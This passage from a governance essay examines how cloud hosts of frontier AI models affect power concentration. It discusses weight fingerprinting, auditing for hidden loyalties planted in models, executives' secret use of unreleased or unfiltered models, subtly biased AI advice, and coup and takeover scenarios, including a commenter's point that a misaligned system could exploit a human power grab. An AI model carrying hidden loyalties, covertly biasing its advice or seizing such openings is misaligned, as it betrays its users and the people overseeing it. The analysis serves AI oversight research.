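As one safeguard, Forethought proposes taking a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and storing it in several safe places. The host could keep one of the copies. The fingerprint is a short string computed from the weights, and almost any change to them would produce a different string. The host could therefore tell if someone had tampered with the model later, but it could not detect a loyalty that was already there when the lab took the fingerprint.

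The report recommends giving independent auditors access to the model's internals, its training data and preferably the code used in training, so they can look for hidden loyalties. A host has the weights on its machines, but there is no public evidence that labs also give hosts the training data. Even with full access, an auditor might miss a loyalty that a much more capable AI had helped to hide.

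The lab also has models that the host never receives. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and begin using it for their own ends. According to Forethought, labs already use models internally for months before releasing them. A host that serves only released versions would not see this use. If AI progress became very fast, a few months could be a large advantage. Even if the lab ran the unreleased model on a cloud company's chips, the company could not tell an executive's plot from ordinary research by looking at its records of how much computing power the lab used.

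Protection against a lab's leaders therefore has to come mostly from inside the lab. The report proposes logging all use of models that lack safeguards, requiring several people to approve that use, and dividing the training work among separate teams. It considers senior executives the most serious insider threat because they might demand exemptions from these rules. A cloud host can't refuse such exemptions if it doesn't know about them.

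### What a host's leaders could do unobserved

A host's leaders could use their copy of a model for private purposes. Microsoft's leaders, for example, could have an OpenAI model fine-tuned to refuse less and run it with the filter off. Microsoft's own staff would be the most likely to notice, but they work for those leaders. If the accounts of the GPT-4 test in India are right, OpenAI might hear of it only through rumours.

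AWS's ban on operator access protects better against a rogue employee than against a decision by Amazon's leaders, who also control the systems that check software updates. An outside body that verified what the machines were running would make secret changes much harder.

A host could also influence other people's decisions. 80,000 Hours is concerned about AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. A host could get a similar result by adding a sentence to the prompts of officials drafting rules for cloud companies. A slight bias in the answers could easily pass for ordinary variation.

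Each host adds another group of executives who might abuse the model and another place from which a thief could copy it. But hosting also means that the lab's leaders are no longer the only people with the released version. Forethought considers sole access especially dangerous, so a second copy has some value even if the host is no more trustworthy than the lab. The host is usually in the weaker position, since the lab may already be using a better model internally.

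### Three hosts for most of the labs

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell models from several competing labs, so a customer can use two labs and still depend on one host. Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent projects, so that a secret loyalty in one would not be enough for a coup. If a US agency used Claude and GPT-5.6 through AWS GovCloud, a loyalty hidden in one model would not affect the other. But Amazon could cut off both, and a fault or hidden instruction in Amazon's software could affect both.

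Dependence on a few cloud providers also gives those companies power over governments. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* warns that this dependence can limit a state's ability to keep essential services running and enforce its own laws. A regulator whose office runs on Azure may hesitate to order Microsoft to do something expensive.

The hosts are likely to keep this position whichever lab does best. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, by the research group AI Now Institute, argues that "the house always wins", because growth in AI increases demand for cloud computing. Competition between labs therefore does little to reduce the hosts' power, and proposals to make hosts police the labs would increase it. *Governing Through the Cloud* recognises the need to regulate the cloud companies themselves.

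*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that a host that enforces a government's export controls could, under different governance, use the same powers to provide monitoring and graduated penalties for computing resources that a community manages together. The community would need real authority over the host, which customers of the three big clouds do not have today.

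There is also a case for keeping control in few hands. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a developer without competitors would have less reason to cut corners on safety, and that fewer people could misuse a dangerous model if only one organisation had it. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that a takeover by a few humans might be the best outcome available if it prevented an AI takeover and were only a tenth as bad. Another replied that a coup leader would have to trust AI systems to seize power while few humans controlled them, which would give a misaligned system an easy opportunity.

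This argument gives little support to having three hosts. They are few enough for a government to pressure them all, but they still compete with one another and with the labs, so the incentive to cut corners remains. Three companies are easier to inspect than thirty, but this helps only if the inspectors are independent.

80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that more actors have the power to run AI. This would help most if local companies operated them. If Amazon, Microsoft or Google did, the host country could inspect the building and perhaps seize the machines, but an American company would still run the model and be subject to orders from the US government.
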